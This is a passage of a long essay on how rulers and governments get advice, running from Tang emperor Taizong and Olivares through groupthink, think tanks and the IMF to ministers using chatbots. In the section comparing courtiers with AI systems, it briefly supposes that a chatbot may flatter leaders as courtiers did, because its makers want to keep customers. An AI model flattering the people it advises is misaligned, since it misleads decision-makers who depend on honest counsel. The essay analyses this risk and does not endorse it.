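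The historian David McMullen gives a less flattering account in *The Big Cats Will Play* (2013). He counted 86 occasions on which an eighth-century collection of court discussions shows Taizong addressing his attendant officials as a group, an average of fewer than four a year over the reign. Nearly a quarter fall in the first two years, only ten come after 642, and none after 645. Wei told the emperor to his face in 638 that he was becoming less willing to hear dissent. Even in the early years, Taizong would often thank a critic, reward him and then disregard the advice.

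These figures are a rough guide, because the officials who kept the records wanted emperors to listen to officials. Ngo (2024) adds in *Ordering Tang China* that Taizong may have influenced some of the records himself, and that he told historians how to describe the violent incident that brought him to power. Taizong spent most of his time inside the palace, among relatives, eunuchs and favourites whose conversations nobody wrote down. McMullen thinks he probably made some of his most disputed decisions there, including some about foreign campaigns, and only afterwards justified them to his official advisers. A leader who tries out a decision on a chatbot before the cabinet meets has a similar private channel.

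The court also heard a narrower range of ideas than its reputation for open argument suggests. McMullen judges that Taizong and his scholars had only one model of the state and did not need to repress alternatives, because none existed. Wei was brave enough to tell the emperor that he was building too many palaces, taxing too heavily or hunting too much, but these criticisms were about how well Taizong was following a theory of government they shared.

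Taizong had grown up as a soldier and was not a natural reader, so he commissioned a digest of more than sixty works on history and government. Wei led the team that completed it in 631. From the philosopher Mencius they took passages about compassion and keeping the people's loyalty. They left out his two most radical doctrines, that heaven and the people together sanction a ruler and that human nature is inherently good. They also omitted his remark that the man to unify the empire would be one who did not enjoy killing. Caution may explain these omissions, since Taizong had killed his own brothers on his way to the throne, but McMullen points out that Mencius's more inward-looking ideas were out of favour with seventh-century writers on government anyway. Either way, Wei, the boldest critic at court, had helped give the emperor a summary that lacked some of the boldest ideas in its sources,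 and an emperor who relied on it could not have known they were missing.

After a failed campaign against Korea, Taizong reportedly lamented that Wei, who had died in 643, would not have let him go ahead. Wei might have stopped him, but Taizong had often ignored his advice.

### A favourite who chose the other advisers

Gaspar de Guzmán, Count-Duke of Olivares, dominated Spanish policy for 22 years as chief minister to Philip IV, who came to the throne in 1621. According to a review of J. H. Elliott's biography of Olivares in The New York Review of Books (1986), this power came more from the king's workload than from his personal weakness. Spain's many councils and committees sent the king huge quantities of papers, and unless he was willing to spend his life reading them, as his grandfather Philip II had done, he needed someone to turn them into a coherent policy. After years of working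 through state papers beside Olivares, Philip could hardly imagine ruling without him.

An AI system that summarises a minister's papers does part of the same job. The minister could come to depend on it in the same way, since a minister who stops reading the originals gradually loses the ability to judge the summaries.

Olivares then reshaped the rest of the advice the king received. The traditional councils were slow, and great aristocrats used them to protect their families' interests, so he moved business to smaller committees called juntas. *Las hechuras del Conde Duque de Olivares* (Gil Martínez, 2015) maps the 147 members of 30 councils and juntas and divides the juntas into two types. Technical juntas dealt with matters such as mines or stamped paper, and their members were mostly career officials. The councils put up little resistance to these juntas, many of which survived Olivares's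 fall. Political juntas took over the most important decisions. Their members were mainly courtiers, including many of Olivares's relatives, and these juntas disappeared when he fell from power. Unlike the councils, juntas had no *fiscal*, the crown's legal officer, which gave the king or his favourite more control over them.

Olivares had plenty of ideas. Spain was full of promoters with schemes for economic recovery, and he took up many of them, including banks, trading companies on the Dutch model, a simpler tax system, and tolerance for Jews whose business was useful to the crown. He also planned a union in which Catalonia, Aragon and Portugal would share both the privileges of Castile and the cost of its wars. But he lacked people able to tell him which of these plans would fail. He had removed his rivals and filled his committees with sycophants, and he eventually complained that he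 had no *cabezas* (heads) left to entrust with affairs of state.

The court in Madrid was astonished when Catalonia rebelled in 1640. The reviewer takes this as a sign of how closed the court was, but adds that Madrid's cabinets in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries were no more sensitive to Catalonia, even without Olivares. Spain's nobles and town governments fiercely opposed Olivares's reforms, but mostly by obstructing them after he had decided on them.

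### Groupthink and the two Cuban crises

Modern research on leaders and advisers owes much to the psychologist Irving Janis, whose *Victims of Groupthink* appeared in 1972. He defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group care so much about agreeing that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. His leading example was the American decision to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

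Janis wanted to know how such able people had accepted such a poor plan. President Kennedy's advisers assumed, for example, that if the Bay of Pigs landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains, although some 80 miles of swamp and jungle lay in between. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then on the White House staff, objected in private memoranda but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him that the decision was made and he should not press the matter. Janis used the term "mindguards" for people who protect a leader from unwelcome views in this way.

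After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy handled his advisers differently than he had before the Bay of Pigs invasion. He stayed away from some of their meetings so that they would speak more freely. They split into smaller groups to work out rival plans, consulted outside experts and paid less attention to rank. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen had the job of challenging everyone's assumptions. The group initially favoured an air strike but moved to a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without war. Much the same people had been involved in the Bay of Pigs failure, so Janis concluded that the procedure had made the difference.

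Janis relied heavily on the participants' memoirs, and records released later have weakened both halves of the comparison. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs in a 1998 article and put more weight on Kennedy's political calculations. Kennedy had campaigned on a tough line toward Cuba and then inherited the plan from his predecessor, so cancelling it would have made him look weak. There was also some dissent. Senator William Fulbright attacked the plan in front of Kennedy and his senior advisers. On this reading, Kennedy heard the objection and went ahead because he thought cancelling would hurt him more politically.

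Kennedy secretly recorded many of the 1962 meetings. The tapes, which the historian Sheldon Stern studied closely, show that on 27 October Kennedy favoured removing American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, while most of his advisers argued against it. He then settled the matter with a smaller group, which kept the promise about Turkey secret from the others. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested such a trade a week earlier, and his colleagues had attacked him for it. So in the meetings that Janis presented as a model, the advisers did consider options beyond an air strike, but they treated one part of the eventual settlement as close to disloyalty.

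### Multiple advocacy and its critics

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), Alexander George assumed that officials would disagree and tried to make their disagreement useful to the president. He listed ways a president can end up with too few options even when his advisers are competent. They may settle their differences beforehand and present a unanimous recommendation. An unpopular option may have nobody to argue for it. The president may depend on one channel for information, or only a plan's supporters may have checked its assumptions.

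George thought multiple advocacy works only if the advocates are reasonably well matched in influence, competence, information, analytical support and bargaining skill. The president or someone close to him must also supervise the argument, and there must be enough time for it. The supervisor, whom George called a custodian, would strengthen the weaker side, bring in new people to speak for neglected options, and arrange for outsiders to test the main assumptions.

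The advocates need to be well matched. If a finance ministry with hundreds of economists debates an environment ministry with six, the leader hears two positions, only one of them properly worked out. AI could narrow that gap by preparing figures and drafts for the smaller ministry, but it could also widen the gap if the finance ministry had better data and could pay for better systems.

I. M. Destler replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, describing the scheme's limits and drawbacks. Presidents have too little time to hear a full debate on every matter, and some of them dislike open argument. George had the national security adviser in mind as custodian, but that official sees the president constantly and usually has strong opinions. Henry Kissinger, who held the post in 1972, was also the president's chief strategist. Officials also have to carry out the president's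 decision, and those who lost the debate may do so half-heartedly.

This last problem doesn't arise with AI systems, since a chatbot won't become resentful when it loses an argument. But chatbots can't resign or refuse to cooperate, which are ways human officials show how strongly they object. A president who knows that the defence secretary will resign over a policy has learned something about it that a written list of arguments would not contain.

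### Counting crises instead of describing them

With two cases, almost any difference between them could explain why one went well and the other badly. For *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth therefore examined 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They used historical accounts to score each crisis for seven defects in the way the government reached its decision:

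- an incomplete survey of the options
- an incomplete survey of the objectives
- failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice
- a poor search for information
- bias in handling the information
- failure to reconsider rejected options
- failure to plan for setbacks

Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more decision-making defects had worse outcomes, with correlations a little above 0.6 on both measures. The relationship is strong, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 19 cases. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8. Only two of the seven defects, the incomplete survey of options and the failure to reconsider rejected ones, directly concern the range of ideas. Governments that planned carefully for setbacks may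 have done better for that reason alone.

The scores also came from accounts by writers who knew how each crisis had ended. A historian will look for good judgement when explaining a success and for ignored warnings when explaining a disaster. In a 1989 reply, David Welch tested the scoring on the missile crisis and argued that the decision-making in 1962 had been considerably more defective than the three researchers allowed. They answered that his reassessment contained major errors. This disagreement over how to score what may be the most thoroughly studied crisis of the century suggests that the scores for obscure crises are uncertain too.

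Steven Kelman, Ronald Sanders and Gayatri Pandit studied more ordinary decisions by interviewing senior executives who ran US federal agencies below cabinet level. Their paper *"Tell It Like It Is"* discusses decisiveness alongside groupthink, because an executive can fail by consulting for too long as well as by consulting too little. A companion article distinguishes decisions that are hard because they are complex from those that are hard because they take courage. More advice helps mainly with the complex ones. If an agency head knows she should close a failing programme but is putting it off, asking a chatbot for ten more options may only give her new reasons to delay.

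### Team B and organised dissent

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment in which panels of outsiders, known together as Team B, received the same secret information as the agency's analysts and wrote competing assessments. Critics thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union, with some reason, since its forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had been too low. The most controversial panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen members known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agency's.

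Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and thought in terms of winning a nuclear war. It criticised the CIA for assuming that Soviet planners reasoned like American ones, which was a fair point about method, but some of its own reasoning was poor. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that such a system might exist anyway. Anne Hessing Cahn, who reviewed the episode in 1993 after the report became public, compared Team B's forecasts with what happened. For example, it had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235.

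The exercise added a position to the range, but nobody set up a panel to argue that the agency was overestimating the threat, so all the pressure on its estimate came from one side. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one part of the spectrum of opinion. The debate was also unequal in the way George had warned about, because relatively junior analysts had to defend the agency's view against people with decades of experience in government.

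In the formal models, a second adviser helps most when he leans the opposite way from the first. Whoever sets up an exercise like this must therefore judge which way the first adviser leans, and in 1976 that was the question in dispute. A minister who tells a chatbot to attack her department's advice has the same problem. If she asks only why the plan is too timid, she will get a fluent case for a bolder one and no argument that the plan already goes too far.

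### From courtiers to AI systems

Famous failures are a poor sample of decisions. Suppose that governments make 80 of every 100 decisions in a small closed circle and 20 after open debate, and that a quarter of each kind fail. A historian who studied only the failures would find that 20 of the 25 came from closed circles and might well blame the circles, although in this example they made no difference. Herek and his colleagues avoided this mistake by including crises that ended well, but most writing about groupthink begins with a disaster.

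Even in a well-chosen case, the outcome has many causes. Olivares had too few independent advisers, but he also had to pay for several wars while Castile was exhausted and silver shipments from America were less reliable than they had been under Philip II. Better counsel might have persuaded him not to billet troops in Catalonia, but Spain would still have been overcommitted.

The human advisers in these cases also had interests, rivals and careers, which caused much of what went wrong. Schlesinger had a place in the White House to protect, and Li Si had a rival to get rid of. A chatbot has no post to lose and needs no courage to deliver bad news. But its makers want to keep customers, so it may still flatter leaders as courtiers did.

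Courtiers' self-interest could also help a ruler. A favourite's rival had good reason to tell the king what the favourite was hiding, and a department that would lose money under a plan will usually find the plan's weak points. Wei Zheng kept sending the emperor criticism that he had not asked for. A chatbot with no stake in the outcome has no reason to volunteer objections unless someone sets it up to do so.

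All these cases concern the range of ideas within one office. Olivares could narrow the advice that reached Philip IV, but he had no say over who advised the king of France. His great rival, Cardinal Richelieu, filled that role. Court history offers no close precedent for the same few AI systems advising both sides of such a rivalry.

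## How think tanks, consultants and international bodies widen or narrow the supply of ideas

Modern governments often share advisers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has advised most developing countries at some point, and a few large consultancies work for dozens of governments at once. These organizations are the closest human precedent for a handful of AI companies advising many leaders. But most of the ideas they pass on started elsewhere, often decades earlier.

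### How a proposal waits for its moment

A policy idea usually begins with someone who has time to work it out, such as an academic or a think-tank researcher. A party's research office or a civil servant may then turn it into something a government could do, and journalists bring it to people who wouldn't read the original paper.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this route in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his three streams in *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research* as problems that people think need attention, proposals that specialists are working on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. The streams mostly run separately, so a proposal can exist for years before anyone has a problem for it to solve. Occasionally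 all three come together and major change becomes possible, often only briefly. Kingdon called this a policy window.

Attention can shift quickly to a new problem, but solutions take a long time to develop (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Proposals circulate among specialists in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup", where people criticise them, combine them and slowly get used to them. Most policy windows close before anyone can use them. One reason, according to the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, is that no single alternative emerges in time.

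If a river floods a town, flood policy may be in the news for three weeks. A minister who wants to act in that time will choose from proposals that already exist. The minister may pick a plan to restore wetlands upstream that an engineer has spent ten years developing, but a plan started on the day of the flood would probably be ready too late.

An AI adviser could help by drafting a workable scheme in an afternoon or mentioning a thirty-year-old pamphlet that the department has forgotten. But a new draft has not had years of criticism, and its opponents have not had time to get used to it. The adviser would also tend to favour ideas that are already common.

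### Britain's move from Keynes to monetarism

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) sorts changes in British economic policy from 1970 to 1989 by how deep they went. Suppose a government pays a pension to relieve poverty in old age. Raising the pension by five pounds is a first-order change, because only the setting of the instrument changes. Replacing the pension with free housing and fuel is a second-order change, because the instrument is new too. A third-order change alters the goal as well, for instance if the government decides that its real aim is to make people save for themselves.

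Hall called the framework behind a policy a paradigm. It covers the goals, the instruments and even what counts as a problem, and it is powerful because people take so much of it for granted. After the Second World War, the British Treasury's paradigm came from John Maynard Keynes. Keynesians thought that the private economy was unstable and that the government could keep unemployment down by adjusting taxes and spending. Monetarists thought that the private economy was stable if left alone, that inflation came from letting the money supply grow too fast, and that the government could not control unemployment through taxes and spending.

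Officials directed the first two kinds of change. They controlled the advice that reached the chancellor (the finance minister) and the forecasts behind it, and largely discounted what outside groups told them before each budget. In 1971 the Bank of England devised a new system of credit control that the Treasury lacked the expertise to examine properly. The money supply rose by 60 per cent in 1972–73.

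The third-order change came from outside. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian economists had not expected and could not fully explain. The Treasury made a series of mistakes. In March 1974, for example, it misjudged how higher oil prices would affect companies and endorsed raising their taxes, then had to give them emergency relief that autumn. As the Treasury lost authority, MPs forced the government to release its secret model of the economy, new research institutes opened, and newspapers took up the argument.

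Most British economists still did not change their minds. According to Hall, nearly all the economists working for the government held Keynesian views about as firmly in 1979 as at the start of the decade. Journalists and a few Conservative politicians, including Margaret Thatcher and Keith Joseph, argued for monetarism. It became government policy because the Conservatives won the 1979 election. Hall thinks the previous government's failures probably did more to win that election than monetarism's appeal. Thatcher then promoted officials who were sympathetic or at least pliable.

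Hall compares Thatcher with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister from 1970 to 1974. Both had promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller state, and both came under intense pressure to change course when unemployment rose, but only Heath gave way. Hall argues that he did so partly because he had no alternative economic theory to fall back on. Heath lacked a developed argument for why the usual remedy was wrong, and a longer list of options would not have given him one.

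A language model trained on British economic writing in 1970 would presumably have recommended Keynesian policies, as nearly every official did. That advice would not necessarily have been wrong, since Thatcher's government had all but abandoned strict targets for the money supply by 1985, after its own officials concluded that they were unworkable. The case suggests that a government whose theory is failing needs an alternative that someone has already worked out, though it is only weak evidence that outsiders are right. Even that need may depend on the period. *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* covers the decades since the 1930s and argues that a paradigm can fail without being replaced wholesale, and that conflicts within the administration can matter as much as elections.

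### Who paid to keep the idea alive

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a think tank, did more than any other British organisation to promote free-market economics before 1979. Its founder, Antony Fisher, had read a condensed version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, which warns against central economic planning. When he visited Hayek in 1947, Fisher intended to go into politics, but Hayek persuaded him to win over journalists and academics first, because politicians and the public would follow them. *Waging the War of Ideas* (Moore, 2025) describes how Fisher learned about mass poultry farming on a trip to the United States and used the profits from his chicken business to start the IEA in 1955.

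For about twenty years its work consisted of obscure pamphlets and quiet seminars, which Prospect's *Why Jeremy Corbyn needs a think tank* calls "a grinding war of attrition". The press then gave it a much larger audience, and Petley (2021), in *‘Well grubbed, old mole!’*, traces how *The Times* and the *Telegraph* papers spread its ideas. *The Times* sent its economics editor, Peter Jay, to Washington in 1969, where he became interested in the monetarist Milton Friedman. In 1976 Jay, a Labour supporter, wrote the key passages of a speech in which the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party that governments could no longer spend their way out of a recession.

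Joseph wanted an openly political organisation. In February 1974 he took the IEA's two leaders, Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon, to lunch to get their blessing for a rival, according to DeSmog's *How the Neoliberal Dream Became the Reality of Thatcherism* (2014). He founded the Centre for Policy Studies that year with Thatcher and Alfred Sherman. That September *The Times* published a speech in which he argued that only controlling the money supply and the budget deficit could beat inflation, and backed him in an editorial. Two weeks after the 1979 election Thatcher wrote to Harris, "The debt we owe you is immense".

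Fisher, a businessman, and his donors paid to keep monetarism in circulation for two decades while it was unpopular, until Kingdon's three streams met. Monetarism would probably have survived without them, because it already had substantial support among American economists, whose university salaries let them keep working on it whatever British officials thought. Fisher's money gave it a route into British politics. The benefit of a wide range across offices is that an idea rejected by one country's experts can last in another country, as monetarism did.

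Money also seems to have affected which version of the idea survived. *Currents of Neo-Liberalism* describes a group linked to Britain's small Liberal Party that published a criticism of trade unions and the universal welfare state in 1957. The group also wanted to spread private property more evenly and break up monopolies. Seldon, who had been close to these Liberals, developed their criticism of the welfare state at the IEA but neglected their proposals for redistribution, because he had come to believe that competition would spread property better. The IEA drew much of its money from business. DeSmog's *Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA)* reports that the IEA admitted in 2018 to receiving money from the oil company BP every year since 1967. Seldon may have been sincere, but a think tank that wanted to break up large companies would have found it harder to raise money from them. Jackson,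 in *The Think Tank Archipelago*, also warns against accepting the pioneers' picture of themselves as marginal thinkers who won by the force of their ideas alone.

Davies (2019), in *Think-tanks, policy formation, and the ‘revival’ of classical liberal economics*, disputes the story of a deliberate campaign. He argues that the IEA's progress was messy and unplanned, that it owed much to chance events as well as academic quality, and that its early publications did not set out a complete alternative to the consensus. He is right that nobody in 1955 could have planned for the inflation of the 1970s, but a patron of unpopular ideas only needs to keep funding them until a crisis comes.

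With a chatbot, a group with no rich backer could now produce a decent pamphlet in a day. Chatbots help less during the twenty years when an idea is ignored and someone has to believe in it enough to keep arguing for it.

### Four national systems

Countries differ in who produces policy ideas. In *The National Origins of Policy Ideas*, Campbell and Pedersen (2014) compared the United States, France, Germany and Denmark. They called a country's policy research organisations, together with the institutions that govern them, a "knowledge regime". Rozbicka's (2015) review of the book, *Policy ideas through the prism of knowledge regimes and framing*, lists the four types of organisation Campbell and Pedersen studied: scholarly institutes, advocacy groups, party research bodies and state research offices.

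In the United States these organisations compete along party lines, and private money has more influence over them than in Europe, especially France. Danish organisations cooperate more and seek consensus. For example, trade unions and employers sit together on Denmark's Economic Council, which discusses reports by independent economists. An American senator can therefore hear opposing proposals, while a Danish minister is more likely to hear one that the main interest groups have already debated.

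The four systems have borrowed from each other over the decades but remain distinct. A related article, *Policy ideas, knowledge regimes and comparative political economy*, adds that when people think their system has stopped being useful, they often try to rebuild it in ways that still reflect national institutions. These differences help keep the range of ideas across offices wide, even where a single country's advice is fairly uniform. A chatbot that officials in Washington, Paris, Berlin and Copenhagen all use gives the four systems a common source of ideas.

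The book says less about which organisations changed policy. Campbell and Pedersen found influence extremely hard to measure, and Rozbicka notes that they compared only a small sample of documents.

### Money, marketing and merit

The number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 to more than 300 in three decades, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy*, which reports on research by Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver. Rich examined the consequences in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), drawing on 135 interviews, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of debates over health care, telecommunications and the 2001 tax cuts. He found that the open ideology of many newer think tanks, and their efforts to get noticed, had made officials trust experts in general less, so each piece of research carried less weight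 even as more organisations produced more of it.

Critics say that money and marketing decide which ideas win. Christopher Lubienski and colleagues scored 162 people at 30 American think tanks and advocacy groups on public influence and scholarly expertise. Only one organisation, the American Enterprise Institute, came in the top five on both, according to EducationHQ's *Beware the powerful influence of think tanks in education*. The political scientist E. J. Fagan argues in an interview with Grossmann, *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (2024), that partisan think tanks replaced the non-partisan experts Congress used to rely on. In Britain, openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* (2023) rated eight of 14 highly influential think tanks as opaque about their funding.

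Merit still has some effect on which think tanks gain influence. In Rich's figures for 66 think tanks in the early 1990s, those with a reputation for credible work got more attention in Congress and the press than ideological ones that marketed themselves hard. openDemocracy's audit ranked the Institute for Fiscal Studies, known for neutral analysis of tax and spending, as the most influential think tank in Britain. An article from the Scholars Strategy Network reports no evidence that think-tank experts are less able than university academics. They also need the skill to sell an argument to politicians, journalists and funders.

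This system gives leaders real ideological competition, but only between ideas that someone will pay for. A tenants' association with a good housing plan may never get it in front of a minister. An AI adviser might mention that plan, since nobody has to pay for each idea it includes. But think tanks with large budgets publish more, and other people quote them more, so their ideas probably make up more of the text that models learn from.

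### One lender and many borrowers

In 1989 the economist John Williamson listed ten reforms that he thought most officials in Washington wanted Latin American governments to adopt, including lower deficits, freer trade and privatisation. He called the list the Washington Consensus. The IMF and the World Bank made many of their loans conditional on such reforms, a practice known as structural adjustment.

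*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) records every reform that the IMF's loan agreements required of borrowers. It counts 55,465 conditions in 131 countries, an average of more than 400 per country. The count contradicts Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, who said of structural adjustment in 2014, "We do not do that anymore" (quoted by the researchers on the politics website Good Authority). According to a University of Cambridge summary, the IMF had pushed harder for market-oriented reforms in recent years. AI companies' descriptions of their own models are likewise no substitute for counting what the models recommend.

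The number of conditions measures how much the IMF demanded, but not whether it gave different countries the same advice. Pensions give a better idea of how uniform international advice was. In 1994 the World Bank recommended that governments add compulsory individual savings accounts to their state pensions. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency that opposed the idea, later counted 30 countries that had fully or partly privatised their compulsory pensions between 1981 and 2014. By 2018, 18 of them had reversed the change. Chile had adopted such accounts in 1981, so the World Bank did not start the trend. But many countries followed within a few years of each other, before most could learn from the others' results.

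These were loans as well as advice, and a government that is about to run out of foreign currency can't ignore the IMF's conditions the way a minister can ignore a chatbot. Where officials studied is a more useful guide to what shared advice does without that pressure. In a 2007 article covering 29 emerging economies from 1977 to 1999, Jeffrey Chwieroth recorded where finance ministers and central bank governors had trained as economists. Governments were more likely to lift controls on the movement of capital when economists from strongly free-market university departments held both posts at the same time. But a president who already wanted to lift the controls might have picked such economists for that reason.

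People with the same training also tend to make the same mistakes. The IMF failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis, and its own evaluation office blamed this partly on groupthink among its economists.

International bodies can also widen a government's choices. In 1985 the World Bank helped to organise a conference on a Yangtze river boat, where Chinese officials and economists heard a Hungarian critic of central planning, an American Keynesian and a former head of West Germany's central bank. China took the advice it found useful but kept a system in which state factories sold a fixed quota at the planned price and anything above that at the market price, though many foreign economists thought this unsound. The effect of a shared adviser on a government seems to depend heavily on how badly the government needs the adviser's money and whether it has its own experts to judge the advice.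 China needed the Bank's money less than an indebted country would have, and it had its own economists.

### Consultancies

Large consultancies sell their experience with other clients. A health ministry that hires one may learn within a week how hospitals abroad shortened their waiting lists, which widens the range of ideas within that ministry. If the firm then gives ten other ministries the same plan, the range across ministries shrinks.

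Governments can limit consultants' influence by restricting their access. Denis Saint-Martin's *Building the New Managerialist State* (2000) compared Britain, Canada and France. It found that the idea of running public services like private companies went further in Britain, where consultants had easy access to the centre of government, than in France, where elite civil servants guarded their own role as advisers. France has since become more open to consultants. A French Senate inquiry found that the state spent more than a billion euros on them in 2021.

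The evidence that consultancies make policy more alike across countries is weaker than the evidence that the IMF does. Many consultancy reports are confidential, so outsiders can't compare the advice a firm gave to different governments. Governments also hire consultants to support decisions they have already made, and in those cases similar reports may only reflect that ministers had already chosen similar policies.

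### The human baseline

Much of the advice governments received before chatbots was therefore already uniform, and AI advice has to be compared with that. Suppose twenty finance ministries ask what to do about pensions. International advisers tell sixteen of them to set up individual accounts, two to raise the retirement age and two to pay everyone a basic pension from taxes. The effective number of options is 1.5. If a chatbot instead recommends individual accounts to ten, a later retirement age to six and a basic pension to four, the effective number is 2.6. The chatbot has widened the ministries' choice considerably compared with the advice they were getting, although it still offers only about half the ideal range for someone who thinks five options deserve equal attention.

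These figures are invented, and the comparison would reverse in other settings. If the twenty offices belonged to American senators from both parties, each with friendly think tanks, the same chatbot might well narrow the range of ideas.

When human advisers gave uniform advice, outsiders also criticised it. While the World Bank was recommending individual pension accounts, the International Labour Organization was paying people to argue against them. A chatbot may have learned from both sides and may mention both, but it can do so only because organisations on both sides paid for the research. The comparison between human and AI advice therefore also depends on how AI affects those organisations.

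### What AI may do to think tanks

There is little evidence on this so far. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, published in May 2026, surveyed and interviewed researchers at British think tanks. They used AI in limited ways, for menial tasks and for publishing and promoting their work. People still came up with the ideas and developed the policies. The researchers' biggest worry was that careless use would lower the quality of policy proposals.

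American policy researchers report a similar caution. The *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by APPAM, an association of public policy researchers, found that 66 per cent of respondents had AI licences through their institution, but only 30 per cent knew of a formal policy on using them. PolicyViz (2026), discussing the same survey, reports that 80 per cent cited concerns about accuracy, reliability or usefulness as a barrier to using AI more. These answers may soon be out of date, and researchers may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot suggested an idea.

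It is also unclear which think tanks AI models rely on. The nearest evidence is about news sources. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a British think tank's analysis of four AI tools, found that they drew on a narrow and inconsistent range of them. FDD (2026), a memo from an American think tank, mentions other researchers' work on how often models cite the broadcaster Al Jazeera. In August 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, which leans right, had five chatbots rate 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria, such as objectivity and research quality. All five favoured left-of-centre institutions, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Color Me Shocked* (2025), a report from a conservative group. The institute had an obvious interest in the result, and a low rating doesn't mean that a chatbot leaves out a think tank's proposals when a minister asks for options.

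AI could threaten think tanks' income as well as newspapers', even though most think tanks give their work away and want other people to repeat it. Think tanks have to convince donors that they matter, and Rozbicka notes that they do this by pointing to citations and to invitations to brief policymakers. If a chatbot offers a minister a think tank's proposal without naming the source, the idea reaches the person who decides, but the think tank has no evidence of this to show its donors. Think tanks do not yet seem to expect this. On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026) found that 45 per cent of respondents expected funding conditions around the world to get worse, but 42 per cent expected their own income to grow.

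## How leaders and their staff use AI, and who supplies it

When a minister asks a civil servant for advice, she usually gets a memo that goes into a file, but an exchange with ChatGPT may exist only in an account on her phone. The public therefore learns about leaders' use of AI from a few released records, what leaders choose to disclose, and reporters. In one case, the American tariffs of April 2025, people have inferred the use of AI from the policy itself.

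### The questions leaders typed

The most reliable evidence of how leaders use AI is the prompts they typed, but governments have released very few of them. In the best-known release, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch describes seven fairly simple questions, including which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. Of these three, only the last could easily affect policy, because a minister will think of training if the answer is that firms lack skills, and of grants if the answer is that they lack money.

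The British government rejected later requests for broader sets of prompts as "vexatious", so nobody outside it can tell whether Kyle's seven prompts are typical. AlgorithmWatch's own requests in Germany produced no prompts. The research ministry replied that its minister had not used chatbots in office, and the chancellery missed its deadline.

In the summer of 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, accidentally revealed that it had used AI. It filed an amendment to a defence bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which reprints a Washington Post investigation, quotes Luna's reply that most staff use it. The chatbot described the amendment but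 may not have suggested it. Its description could still matter, because busy colleagues may read only the summary.

### What leaders say about themselves

Ulf Kristersson himself said that he used chatbots for second opinions, so there is little doubt that he did. It is less clear how much they mattered. Thanh Danh's *AI in government?* (2025) quotes his spokesman, who said that no security-sensitive information goes into the chatbots and that the prime minister uses them "more as a ballpark". Kristersson also said that other members of his cabinet use AI in their daily work. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, warned that relying on a chatbot for simple things makes people overconfident in it. Mathias Sundin of Sweden's AI Commission thought Kristersson had used it correctly, as a reference source. Parliament confirmed Kristersson for a second term on 30 November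 2026 (Cole, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, 2026). The ban on government employees using ChatGPT and Claude in a browser had been in place for a month by then, so he may have had to change his habits.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has described much heavier use. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* in December 2025 that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks it to put them in order and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and tries again, usually four or five times.

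This is the clearest account of a minister getting ideas from an AI adviser. At two or three ideas a round, he would see eight to fifteen suggestions on a subject. That seems like a wider range than most ministers get from their staff in an afternoon, though many of the suggestions are probably variations on his own thoughts, since he starts from those. Other ministers who use Claude in the same way could get similar additions to their own ideas.

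AlgorithmWatch asked for these prompts, and the ministry replied that Wildberger had used no chatbots in his function as minister. That could be consistent with his having used Claude if those sessions were private. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (2026) prints questions from opposition MPs with the government's answers. In it, the MPs say he told *Die Zeit* that his use was private. AlgorithmWatch objects that a digital minister who structures his thoughts with a chatbot is hardly doing so outside his job. The MPs asked whether he had used chatbots for official work. In July 2026 the government answered by referring them to general remarks about human responsibility. It named no models and released no prompts.

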